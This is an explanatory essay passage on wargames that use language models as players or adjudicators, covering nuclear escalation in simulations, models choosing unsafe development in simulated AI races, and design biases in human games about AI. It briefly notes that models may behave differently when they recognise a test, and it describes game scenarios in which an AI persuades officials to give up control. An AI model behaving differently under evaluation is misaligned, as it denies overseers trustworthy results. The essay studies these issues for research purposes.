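The American officials in the 26 wargames that Reid Pauly examined were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the models in Payne's simulations, but the comparison is loose. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) pointed out that the governments in Payne's crises often faced a first strike or annihilation, and that Payne did not use the companies' best models.

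Time limits seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. This resembles the attacks near the end of Intelligence Rising, where players also had little to lose by gambling. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. Playing every storyline many times, with and without a deadline, would separate them, and using models as players makes such a test practical.

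The rules also caused some of the worst outcomes. To represent accidents, the program had a small probability of replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice substituted it for a less extreme, though already drastic, action that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result in a similar crisis. Two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided even the demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

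League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come more from a game's objectives than from the model's disposition. By contrast, Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the training text, which contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Unlike Payne's game, theirs began without set goals and let players invent their moves.

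A larger experiment could separate the effects of those two differences. Researchers could play the crisis with and without a set goal, and with either a list of moves or free-form actions, which makes four combinations. Fifty runs of each would take 200 runs per model, more than any organiser could run with generals. If nuclear use rose only when Red had a goal, whatever the form of the moves, League and Dawson's explanation would be much better supported.

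A full record also lets researchers correct their own mistakes. *Age of LLM* (2026), a paper on a strategy contest between models, withdrew an earlier claim that the players had failed at deterrence. The apparent failure was largely a product of the rules, which resolved missile launches in secret.

### ChatGPT as Russia

A model can also play one side against people. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which took the role of Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, escorted by naval vessels, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The prompt gave weights to Russian priorities and institutions, and penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval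 or unrest at home.

When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT, playing Russia, sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. Some of the allied players wanted to keep pressing Russia, while others feared losing the argument in public. Splitting an alliance is a realistic aim for Russia, and it gave the players a specific problem to argue about.

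The Russia experts who reviewed the game recognised the use of ambiguity and deniable pressure, but found ChatGPT's Russia too logical and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat. The prompt rewarded caution and left out Vladimir Putin's personal style, so the result is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT is cautious by nature. ChatGPT also made factual errors. It justified a safety zone with a maritime convention that does not provide for one, an error the Latvian attaché noticed, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia does not sell there.

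The experts judged whether the moves seemed plausible, but no human team played Russia for comparison. Wolfe writes that it is still hard to check whether such behaviour is accurate. Russia specialists could have played the same five turns, and other experts could have rated both sets of moves without knowing which was which.

### Simulated AI races

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play a simple race between AI companies. In each round, every company secretly chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development adds 1 point of progress, while unsafe development adds 1.5 and brings a higher payoff in that round. With two companies, the race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two share them if they are level. But a winner may lose everything, with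 a probability that grows with the share of its choices that were unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

In a nine-round race where both companies always choose safe development, each finishes with 59 points. If both always choose unsafe development, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, but only about 7 when it is 90%. Each company is still tempted to choose unsafe development, because a company that does so once against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

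Pham and colleagues first checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow this game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model like this can make moves that look sensible without keeping track of who is ahead. Larger models would probably do better, but this audit did not cover them.

They then compared seven other models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study. The table shows how often some of the players chose unsafe development in the first five rounds, and how closely their play over whole races matched four patterns found in the human data. All figures are percentages.

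| Player | Unsafe choices | Cautious start | Aggressive start | Catching up | Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56 | 39 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 | 52 | 33 | 3 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 17 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83 | 0 | 83 | 17 | 0 |

The models differ greatly from one another, but most vary much less from race to race than people do. A finer analysis of the opening rounds found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while all 60 of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two. A researcher who ran the race with one model would therefore get a consistent answer, but another model might give the opposite one.

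Small changes to the prompt also affected whether leading or trailing companies cut corners on safety more often, which is an important question about a real AI race. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). After the researchers described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it made unsafe choices more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

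### Models that decide what happens

Other organisers keep human players and hand part of the facilitator's job to a model. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, faculty running a game about a Chinese invasion use a language model to help write the intelligence summaries that students receive. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes a trial in which models interpreted the rules, assisted players, ran a side by themselves and generated scenarios.

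In Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, five human teams play the American and Chinese governments, two AI companies, and a group made up of Europe and its allies. In each of six rounds, each team submits up to three free-form actions. An AI game master processes them all together without dice, narrates the results and changes each team's scores. Using an AI solves a practical problem, because a human facilitator struggles to work out the combined effect of up to 15 secret moves in a few minutes.

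The game takes its world from *AI 2027*. Its briefing includes the stolen weights and the misaligned AI, and presents them as part of the trajectory the world is on. The teams can try to change that trajectory, but a game master that starts from the same story may steer them back towards it. If a run ends like *AI 2027*, the players' decisions may have had little effect on the outcome.

### Five failure modes

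Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that organisers should not use any wargame involving language models to inform planning or policy without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe for that use, with evidence others can check. Matlin names five ways such games fail, each illustrated below.

- Decision laundering: an official who already wants to blockade a rival runs the simulation until it supports a blockade, then presents this as the simulation's advice. If one run in ten favours a blockade, 20 runs have an 88% chance of producing at least one that does.
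- Adjudication opacity: a model announces that inspectors missed a secret data centre, without giving a rule or any odds. The players cannot tell whether inspections are weak or the model just wrote a dramatic turn.
- Role collapse: a model playing Beijing gradually starts to argue like an American policy analyst. In the NATO game, ChatGPT's Russia at one point proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which seemed unconnected to any Russian goal.
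- Escalation through adjudication: a player orders a naval patrol, and the adjudicating model writes that it rammed a fishing boat and killed 12 people. Both governments then respond to deaths that neither chose to cause.
- Failure of strategic imagination: the models repeat familiar moves and never think of anything like the kerosene in Tehran's kitchens, which a human planner noticed in one of Schelling's games.

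Human facilitators can cause most of these problems too. The moderator in Paris who raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan also escalated the game through adjudication. But players can ask a human moderator to explain a ruling, and they know that another moderator might have ruled differently. A model's ruling can look more neutral than it is, especially when the same model gives similar rulings in every run.

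Matlin and the people who run these games disagree less than the paper's title, "AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts", suggests. Matlin thinks open-ended wargames are useful today for stress-testing models that might influence real decisions. League and Dawson also want models in wargames, because officials will increasingly consult models in a crisis, but they want researchers to calibrate the models and the games first. Payne calls simulation a powerful tool, but only if researchers check it against known patterns of human reasoning. They differ mostly on how much checking must come before anyone acts on a result.

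Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, rejects models as players more firmly. In Cohen's experience, good designers treat a game as an expensive, one-off research project in which the ending may matter less than how the players got there. A model does not start a game with a grudge against the facilitator, and it does not forget things as people do. Prompting it to dislike the Chinese delegation is a poor substitute for a real grudge. Cohen also doubts that a game's secrets would be safe with a model, though running it on an isolated computer would solve much of that problem.

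### What hundreds of runs can add

Repeating runs makes an estimate more precise but does not correct its bias. Suppose a model escalates in 80% of runs, while real officials would do so in 20%. After 500 runs, researchers could be confident that the model's rate lies between about 76% and 84%, but they would know no more about the officials' rate.

The correction applied earlier to games with the same facilitator also applies to games with the same model. If the correlation between runs is again 0.2, then 500 runs provide about as much information as five independent ones about how a varied group of leaders would behave, and 5,000 runs would provide hardly any more. Adding different models helps more, although they were trained on much of the same text.

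Pham and colleagues found that models also respond to different things than people do. The rival's previous move best predicted what people did next, while the gap between the companies best predicted what GPT-5-nano did. This kind of difference can distort comparisons between two conditions, so researchers would need to check each comparison against at least a few human games. A constant bias would be less of a problem because it would cancel out. If a model paused 30 percentage points too often whatever the size of its lead, the measured effect of a larger lead would still be right.

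More capable models may not solve the problem, because reasoning well and imitating people are different skills. Real negotiators often reach a compromise without a clear plan, but in the three negotiations simulated in *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation* (2026), models using their built-in reasoning tended to settle on outcomes in which an authority decides.

Simulations of an AI race have a further problem, which is that newer models have probably learned from *AI 2027* or the many online discussions of it. A model told that it runs the leading American AI company, and that China has just stolen the company's model weights, may continue the plot it has read. Five hundred runs could then all be retellings of one written scenario. Changing the names would hide some of the resemblance. Researchers could also run the same game with a model whose training data ends before the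 story came out, and see whether thefts, secret misalignment and races to deploy become less common. The comparison would be imperfect because the older model would also be less capable, but nobody appears to have published one.

Using language models as players is easier to justify when the question is about the models themselves. If a president's staff would consult a model in a crisis, its advice in 500 simulated crises is direct evidence about that model. A language model may also play the AI better than a person would in a game like the AI Futures Project's, though it would still be pretending to be a far more capable system. The main worry with these uses is that a model may act differently when it recognises a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports such a difference in its title.

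Models can also look for loopholes in a plan, since experts can check afterwards whether each one is real. A loophole that a model finds in 1% of runs has a better than 99% chance of turning up at least once in 500 runs. Human opponents should still look for loopholes too, because more runs won't reveal the ones the model can't find.

Finally, organisers could try out their rules on models before inviting people. Models could play the last turn of Intelligence Rising hundreds of times, with and without a rule that rewards players when a rival succeeds safely. If the reward made several different models delay deployment, the designers would have good reason to test it in their next few human games, although the result wouldn't prove that people would delay too.

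## How players, rules and facilitators bias the outcome

Language models could help designers test whether a rule changes a game's result, but somebody has to suspect the rule first. Professional wargamers have long kept lists of common problems. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) defines a pathology as anything that stops a game from meeting an objective it could have met, and describes dozens, from badly chosen players to careless analysis. Most of its examples come from US military games about familiar kinds of warfare, but games about advanced AI have the same weaknesses, and designers have fewer facts to correct them with.

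### Who plays

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the players of Intelligence Rising as mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, whom the organisers found largely by word of mouth. Players who already worry about AI probably bias a game by treating AI as dangerous and treaties as worth trying. At least one team championed AI safety in almost every game, and the facilitators concede that players' own beliefs may explain this.

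Teams can magnify such a bias. Suppose 80% of the people who accept an invitation would favour a pause, compared with 40% of the officials they represent. If teams of three decide by majority vote, about 90% of the invited teams would favour a pause, compared with about 35% of teams of officials. The gap grows from 40 percentage points between individuals to about 54 between teams.

Players' professions also affect what they focus on. In Intelligence Rising, people with technical backgrounds often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while people from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. Weuve and colleagues add that players given a role far above their experience fall back on the level of work they know. They think a former ambassador could play the US President but a junior naval officer probably could not. An AI researcher playing the President might spend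 a crisis on the details of a safety test.

Evidence is mixed on whether inviting more experienced players reduces bias. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017) compared 38 professionals, who had an average of 15 years' experience, with students who had none. Both groups played a simulation game about when to invest in defences against cyberattacks. The professionals understood the delay before an investment pays off no better than the students did, and both groups made similar errors about unpredictable attacks. But the professionals learned more from repeated play about the need to invest early. Experts might therefore play much like novices in an exercise that is run only once.

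The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared how political elites and ordinary citizens responded to the same experiments, and found a significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons. This seems to suggest that ordinary citizens can stand in for elites as players, but in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) caution that more experiments with real effects are needed to be confident of this. An experiment that changes nobody's answers will make any two groups look alike. Most were also survey experiments, in which nobody faced an opponent.

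When a game covers a new subject, few people know much about it, and the rest may not realise how little they know. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (Downes-Martin, 2009) cites research in which the least competent quarter of people tended to place themselves in the second-highest quarter. Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the US Naval War College, suggests testing or surveying players and repeating games with the same core group. The cybersecurity experiment gives some support for repeating games. But a group that plays the same game five times also learns its quirks, and its five runs are no longer independent. Organisers therefore need new players if they want to know how often something happens, though experienced players may be better for finding good strategies.

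### Mirror-imaging China

The Soviet side in Schelling's games was cautious partly because the Americans playing it were cautious. In AI games, China is the role most exposed to this problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that their mostly Western players were much more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. Players grew more confident in all the roles over the years, but the facilitators could not tell whether confident portrayals were more accurate.

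These players portrayed a Chinese government that took AI safety at least as seriously as the American one and worked closely with Chinese companies. The concern for safety may be mirror-imaging, since many of the players were worried about AI themselves. The close cooperation looks more like a stereotype. Weuve and colleagues warn about both errors, in which players give the enemy their own way of thinking or follow its supposed doctrine too rigidly. Either portrayal could still be right, but if they are wrong, they probably make China seem steadier and easier to reach an agreement with than it would be.

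The facilitators also became more willing to accept China winning an AI race, apparently in part because the players representing China had tended to put safety first. If that caution came from the players themselves, who were Westerners like the facilitators, it was weak evidence of how China would act.

Weuve and colleagues recommend special preparation for people who play the enemy. Organisers could also measure the bias by having a team of Western AI researchers and a team of specialists on Chinese politics each play China and make the same ten decisions. If the researchers accepted seven proposed agreements and the specialists accepted three, organisers would at least know that the choice of players mattered, though the specialists could be wrong too. Running the game with Chinese players would be better still. They might assume that Washington thinks as they do, and comparing the two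 sets of runs would show what each side assumes about the other.

### Nothing at stake

Players don't have to live through the wars they start in a game, which probably makes them more willing to gamble. In 2002, the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury reported an experiment in which people chose between safer and riskier bets. People became much more cautious when the experimenters multiplied the real money at stake by 20 or more, but multiplying imaginary money hardly changed their behaviour. Even the real sums were tiny compared with what a president would be risking in a war.

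Bored players also tend to take disruptive actions, according to Weuve and colleagues, and players who feel they have no control behave in much the same way. In The Endgame, the team playing the public attempted a coup, which may be an example.

Being watched can restrain players, and may have done so in the official wargames that Reid Pauly studied. Weuve and colleagues note that players often change their behaviour when people from their own organisation observe the game, or when they know who will read the report. An audience probably pushes players towards what their profession considers sensible, which could mean distrusting China for a security official or proposing a pause for an AI safety researcher.

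Organisers can give players' decisions some consequences by telling players that they will return the following week to the game world as they left it. Keeping players' names out of the report reduces pressure from outside readers, but not from the other people in the room.

### A known last turn

A game rewards betrayal when the players know which turn is the last. Suppose two governments, A and B, have agreed to pause AI research, and each secretly chooses every turn whether to keep the agreement or cheat. The table shows the points each government earns per turn, with A's first.

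| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. On any single turn each government earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would rather keep the agreement than both cheat. If they know that the game lasts five turns, they can reason backwards from the end:

1. On turn five there is no future cooperation to protect, so both cheat.
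2. On turn four, both expect cheating on turn five whatever they do now. Keeping the agreement earns them no later reward, so both cheat.
3. The same reasoning applies to turns three, two and one. The agreement never takes effect, and each government ends with 5 points instead of 15.

Real players rarely follow this reasoning all the way back. In 1986, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported an experiment in which students played 25 prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each, with changing opponents. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then cheated, and they planned to cheat earlier as they played more games. A game with only four or five turns has no room for the long period of cooperation that ten rounds allow. Some of the agreements in Intelligence Rising that broke down in the closing minutes may have failed for this reason.

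If players don't know which turn will be the last, they can't reason backward from it. Let *d* be the probability that the game continues after each turn, and suppose that each government responds to cheating by cheating for the rest of the game. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *d*) points on average, and cheating immediately is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping it is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more. If the facilitator rolls a die after each turn and ends the game on a 1 or a 2, keeping the agreement is worth 9 points and cheating is worth 7. In a 2005 experiment, the economist Pedro Dal Bó found that people cooperated more when a random draw could end the game than when they knew the last round in a game of the same expected length.

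Organisers would also have to hide the schedule, since a player who knows the room is booked until five o'clock can easily work out which turn will be the last. Players are good at noticing signals that designers did not intend. Weuve and colleagues mention a naval officer who played a computer game called NAVTAG with his radars switched off. When the computer changed from two-minute turns to 30-second turns, he knew missiles were on their way, so he turned on the radars and shot the missiles down.

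A real AI race might also have something like a last turn, if the first superintelligence could end the competition, but rivals would probably not know exactly when it would arrive. A game could keep superintelligence as a possible end point without telling players when the session will end. If players still attacked when a rival approached superintelligence, it would be harder to dismiss the attacks as a product of the game's schedule.

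### Two years in half an hour

Each half-hour turn in Intelligence Rising covers two years, so negotiations that would take six months get seven and a half minutes. This favours moves that one team can order alone, such as a theft, a strike or an export ban. Designing inspections or winning over a legislature takes longer, so games probably make cooperation look harder and governments look less capable than they really are. RAND's Day After exercises have less of this bias, because players spend two hours on a meeting that might last about that long in reality.

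Organisers under time pressure also skip ahead. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, in an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, points out that a military game, unlike a chess game, has to finish on schedule. If players have not reached the phase that interests the sponsor, the director usually jumps forward and assumes the decisions they would have made in between. Rubel writes that the game then becomes "a sort of story told by the umpires". In effect, the organisers have hurriedly written a scenario and left the players to decide its ending.

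Rubel suggests letting some games stop before they meet all their objectives, then starting the next game where the previous one ended. For an AI game, organisers could spread treaty negotiations over several evenings, or give players a draft to amend. If agreements survived much more often in those games, lack of time would be part of the reason they fail in others.

### A human playing a superintelligence

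Human players cannot come up with plans that are beyond human ability, so the AI in a game is likely to be less inventive than a real superintelligence. But a facilitator may let the AI's plans succeed simply because it is supposed to be superhuman, which would make it too powerful. These errors could partly cancel out, or either could be larger, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

The odds a facilitator assigns can affect the outcome more than the players' plan, and the game provides no evidence about whether those odds are right. Suppose the AI must persuade three key officials to give up control. If the facilitator gives it a 90% chance with each official, it persuades all three about 73% of the time, compared with about 13% if each chance is 50%.

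Players also have to guess what the AI wants. They may give it a human fear of death or desire for revenge, or copy an AI from a story. The AI Futures Project rolls dice for the AI's goals, which prevents the player from choosing a favourite motive, but the player still has to decide how an AI with those goals would behave.

Organisers can give the AI's side real advantages, such as more time to think, access to the other teams' secret moves, or a larger team. One proposal is to let an online audience play the AI together, so that it can do more at once than any single opponent. This would simulate speed and attention better than intelligence. Organisers could also ask a specialist to judge whether each attempt to deceive someone or break into a system would work. Any finding about how the players lost control would then depend on assumptions about the AI's abilities, such as how reliably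 it can persuade officials.

### The facilitator as an author

When players can attempt anything, a facilitator has to decide what happens next. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that common methods for doing this break down on new problems, where people have little experience or data. One cause, in this account, is that people mistake adjudicators for impartial controllers when they are the dominant players in such games. A facilitator can consult records of earlier battles to rule on a tank battle, but has to make up much of the answer when ruling on the first rogue AI. Writing a scenario such as *AI 2027* requires the same kind of invention, but the facilitator has far less time to do it.

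Facilitators push events towards what they find plausible, and perhaps also towards what makes a lively session. Small differences in their judgement build up over several rulings. A plan that needs three favourable rulings succeeds about 4% of the time if the facilitator gives each step a one-in-three chance, and 12.5% of the time if another gives each step an even chance. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising had also designed the game, so their assumptions could affect both the rules and the rulings.

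Written rules do not remove this problem, because people write them too. Rubel recalls a game for students in which the officers commanding the air force kept complaining about the results. The staff eventually found that the computer assumed American tactical aircraft were only 25% effective at night. Programmers had added that figure years earlier, before pilots had modern infrared equipment and night-vision goggles. The staff caught the error because experienced players could see that the results were wrong. Few players could spot a similar error in a rule about how quickly AI automates research.

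Facilitators can also distort decisions by not explaining results. Rubel points out that players often learn that a move failed but not why. A real commander would also be uncertain, but the players' ignorance comes only from the umpires' lack of time. In an AI game, players told that their company's safety research has failed might respond differently if they knew whether it had too few researchers or used the wrong method.

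Rubel proposes making umpires keep track of the major assumptions behind their rulings. Facilitators could also write down each action's odds of success before rolling the dice. To measure how much the choice of facilitator matters, organisers could send the same 20 written actions to five facilitators and compare the odds they give. This would take each facilitator about an hour. If their estimates for an attack on a data centre ranged from 10% to 80%, a single facilitator's result would be weak evidence about such attacks.

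### Bosses, senior players and sponsors

*The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes how the game director's superiors, senior players and the sponsor who asked for the game can interfere with it before or during play. Downes-Martin once watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game while playing it, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had sponsored it. In another case, a sponsor's staff told him what the sponsor's main objective was, but he insisted on meeting the sponsor, who flatly contradicted them.

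Downes-Martin also borrows three risk factors that researchers found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The people responsible thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where others could not exactly reproduce an experiment. He thinks all three may be present in any wargame about an important security issue. AI games are hard to reproduce, and many of their designers had strong views about AI races before running a game. These are good reasons for safeguards, even if everyone involved is honest.

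Officials and contractors raised similar concerns when the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's wargames for *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023). They said organisers can design a game so that a particular conclusion is likely. Contractors have a financial reason to please a sponsor who may hire them again. Officials at one military command wondered whether an aerospace contractor was using a game it ran to promote systems it was selling. The Pentagon's own staff can also be biased, for example because they want to spare their leaders embarrassment. GAO's evidence on this comes mainly from interviews, so it doesn't establish how many games are affected.

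Sponsors' interests could push AI games in different directions. A group that wants to raise awareness of AI risk has reason to prefer fast progress and frequent crises. An AI company might prefer a game in which voluntary cooperation works and companies respond competently. The Long Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on catastrophic risks, initially funded the research on Intelligence Rising, and about half of the 43 games had paying clients. The facilitators disclosed this and received a fixed fee for the paid games, so they did not earn more for a frightening result. Nobody appears to have published evidence of a sponsor changing the outcome of an AI game.

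Downes-Martin advises game directors to ask the sponsor in person what they want, why they want it, why they do not already have it, and when they are due to leave their post. The answers can reveal that a sponsor wants support for a decision they have already made. If a superior orders a change during the game, the director should state in the final report who asked for it and what effects it is likely to have. GAO also describes structural protections. Federally funded research centres can refuse work that would compromise their objectivity, and the Naval War College's wargamers do not report to their sponsors' commanders. Rubel proposed an independent inspector to observe major military games and report on them.

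He also suggests using the report on an exercise to judge how far it was really a game. A proper game report analyses events, such as plans and their results, while a report on a discussion records only what people said. Sponsors who want control can settle the events beforehand and choose who discusses them. RAND's Day After exercises are discussions by this standard because their events are prewritten, but RAND reports the results as players' views.

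### Does playing inform people or persuade them?

A player may leave a game thinking an event is more likely because they learned something about it, or only because they spent hours imagining it. Psychologists have shown that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, although neither group received new evidence.

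Imagining can also change behaviour. In a 1982 study, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter told some householders about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. Players in a game have to imagine much more than these householders did, and they also make choices, argue for them and see what follows.

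However, imagining an event does not always make it seem more likely. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Cialdini and two colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Doing so made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely if they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Games may therefore favour dangers that are easy to act out, such as a missile strike, over slow or abstract ones. Players of Intelligence Rising often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators wondered whether this was good judgment about markets or a failure to imagine something unfamiliar, and pointed to the power of the East India Company in the 1700s.

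That example also suggests a reply to the charge that games merely persuade. Someone who cannot picture how an event would happen may be giving it too low a probability, and a game can correct this by showing a route. Suppose a player gives a 1% chance to a company gaining effective control of a government. The game then shows a three-step route to that outcome, and the player puts the chances of the steps at 50%, 40% and 30%, each given the steps before it. That route alone has a 6% chance, so the original 1% was inconsistent with the player's own judgments. But watching the steps happen in the game may have inflated those judgments. If a calmer estimate would give each step a 20% chance, the route has a 0.8% chance, and the game has misled the player.

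It also helps to ask what players would have seen if the world were different. If the organisers make superintelligence arrive in every run, players will see it arrive whether real AI progress is fast or slow, so its arrival is no evidence of fast progress. The designers of Intelligence Rising sped up AI progress in the game partly so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had thought. The game's pace turned out to be fairly realistic, so players who drew that conclusion ended up with more accurate beliefs, but the game's speed had given them no evidence for it.

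An experiment could separate persuasion from information by randomly assigning people to a game with fast or slow AI progress. If each group left expecting the pace it had played, the game would be persuading people without informing them. A third group could read a plain memo with the same arguments. Scoring everyone's forecasts against events would then show whether any group had become more accurate.

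### A better design

Suppose organisers want to know whether a known last turn causes governments in a game to break an agreement to pause. They could build the study as follows:

- One team designs the game, another facilitates it and a third analyses it. Adjudicators receive only written actions, without names, and neither they nor the analysts know which version a group is playing.
- The organisers randomly assign 60 groups to two versions. Half of the groups know which turn is the last, and a die decides when the game ends for the rest. Every group has the same briefing, and each facilitator runs equal numbers of both versions.
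- Before the first run, the organisers and some outside experts write down how often they expect the agreement to break in each version, and what result would change their minds.
- After the study, the organisers publish the briefing, every action, every ruling with its odds and dice rolls, and every departure from the plan.

If governments break the agreement in 75% of runs with a known ending and in 40% of the others, 30 runs of each version would have about an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant difference. Those 60 runs are more than the 43 that Intelligence Rising's facilitators held in four years, but this question needs only the negotiation and the turns that follow, which might take an hour. A study of this size is realistic for a short game, since the larger sample reported in *Human vs. Machine* had 214 participants in 48 teams.

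Organisers can tell how much they learned from a game if they record their predictions beforehand. If they expected the agreement to break 80% of the time and it broke 75% of the time, the game mostly confirmed what they already believed. If they had expected 30%, the result gave them a good reason to reconsider. Without a written prediction, people can easily convince themselves afterwards that they knew the result all along.

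The published log should include the players' reasons as well as their moves. Weuve and colleagues quote Downes-Martin's estimate that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and disappears unless somebody records it immediately. After each decision, players could spend a minute writing down their reasons before they hear the result. Organisers would have to remove names from the log before publishing it, and perhaps also dangerous details, such as a workable plan for attacking a power grid. GAO found barriers to sharing wargame data even within the Pentagon, so organisers should agree on the rules for release before inviting anyone.

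With a log of the facilitator's rulings and the players' moves, readers can replace an assumption they disagree with. Suppose a run ended in disaster because a facilitator gave retraining a one-in-three chance of working and the roll failed. A reader who thinks the chance should have been two in three can disregard the ending and still learn from what the players did before the roll.
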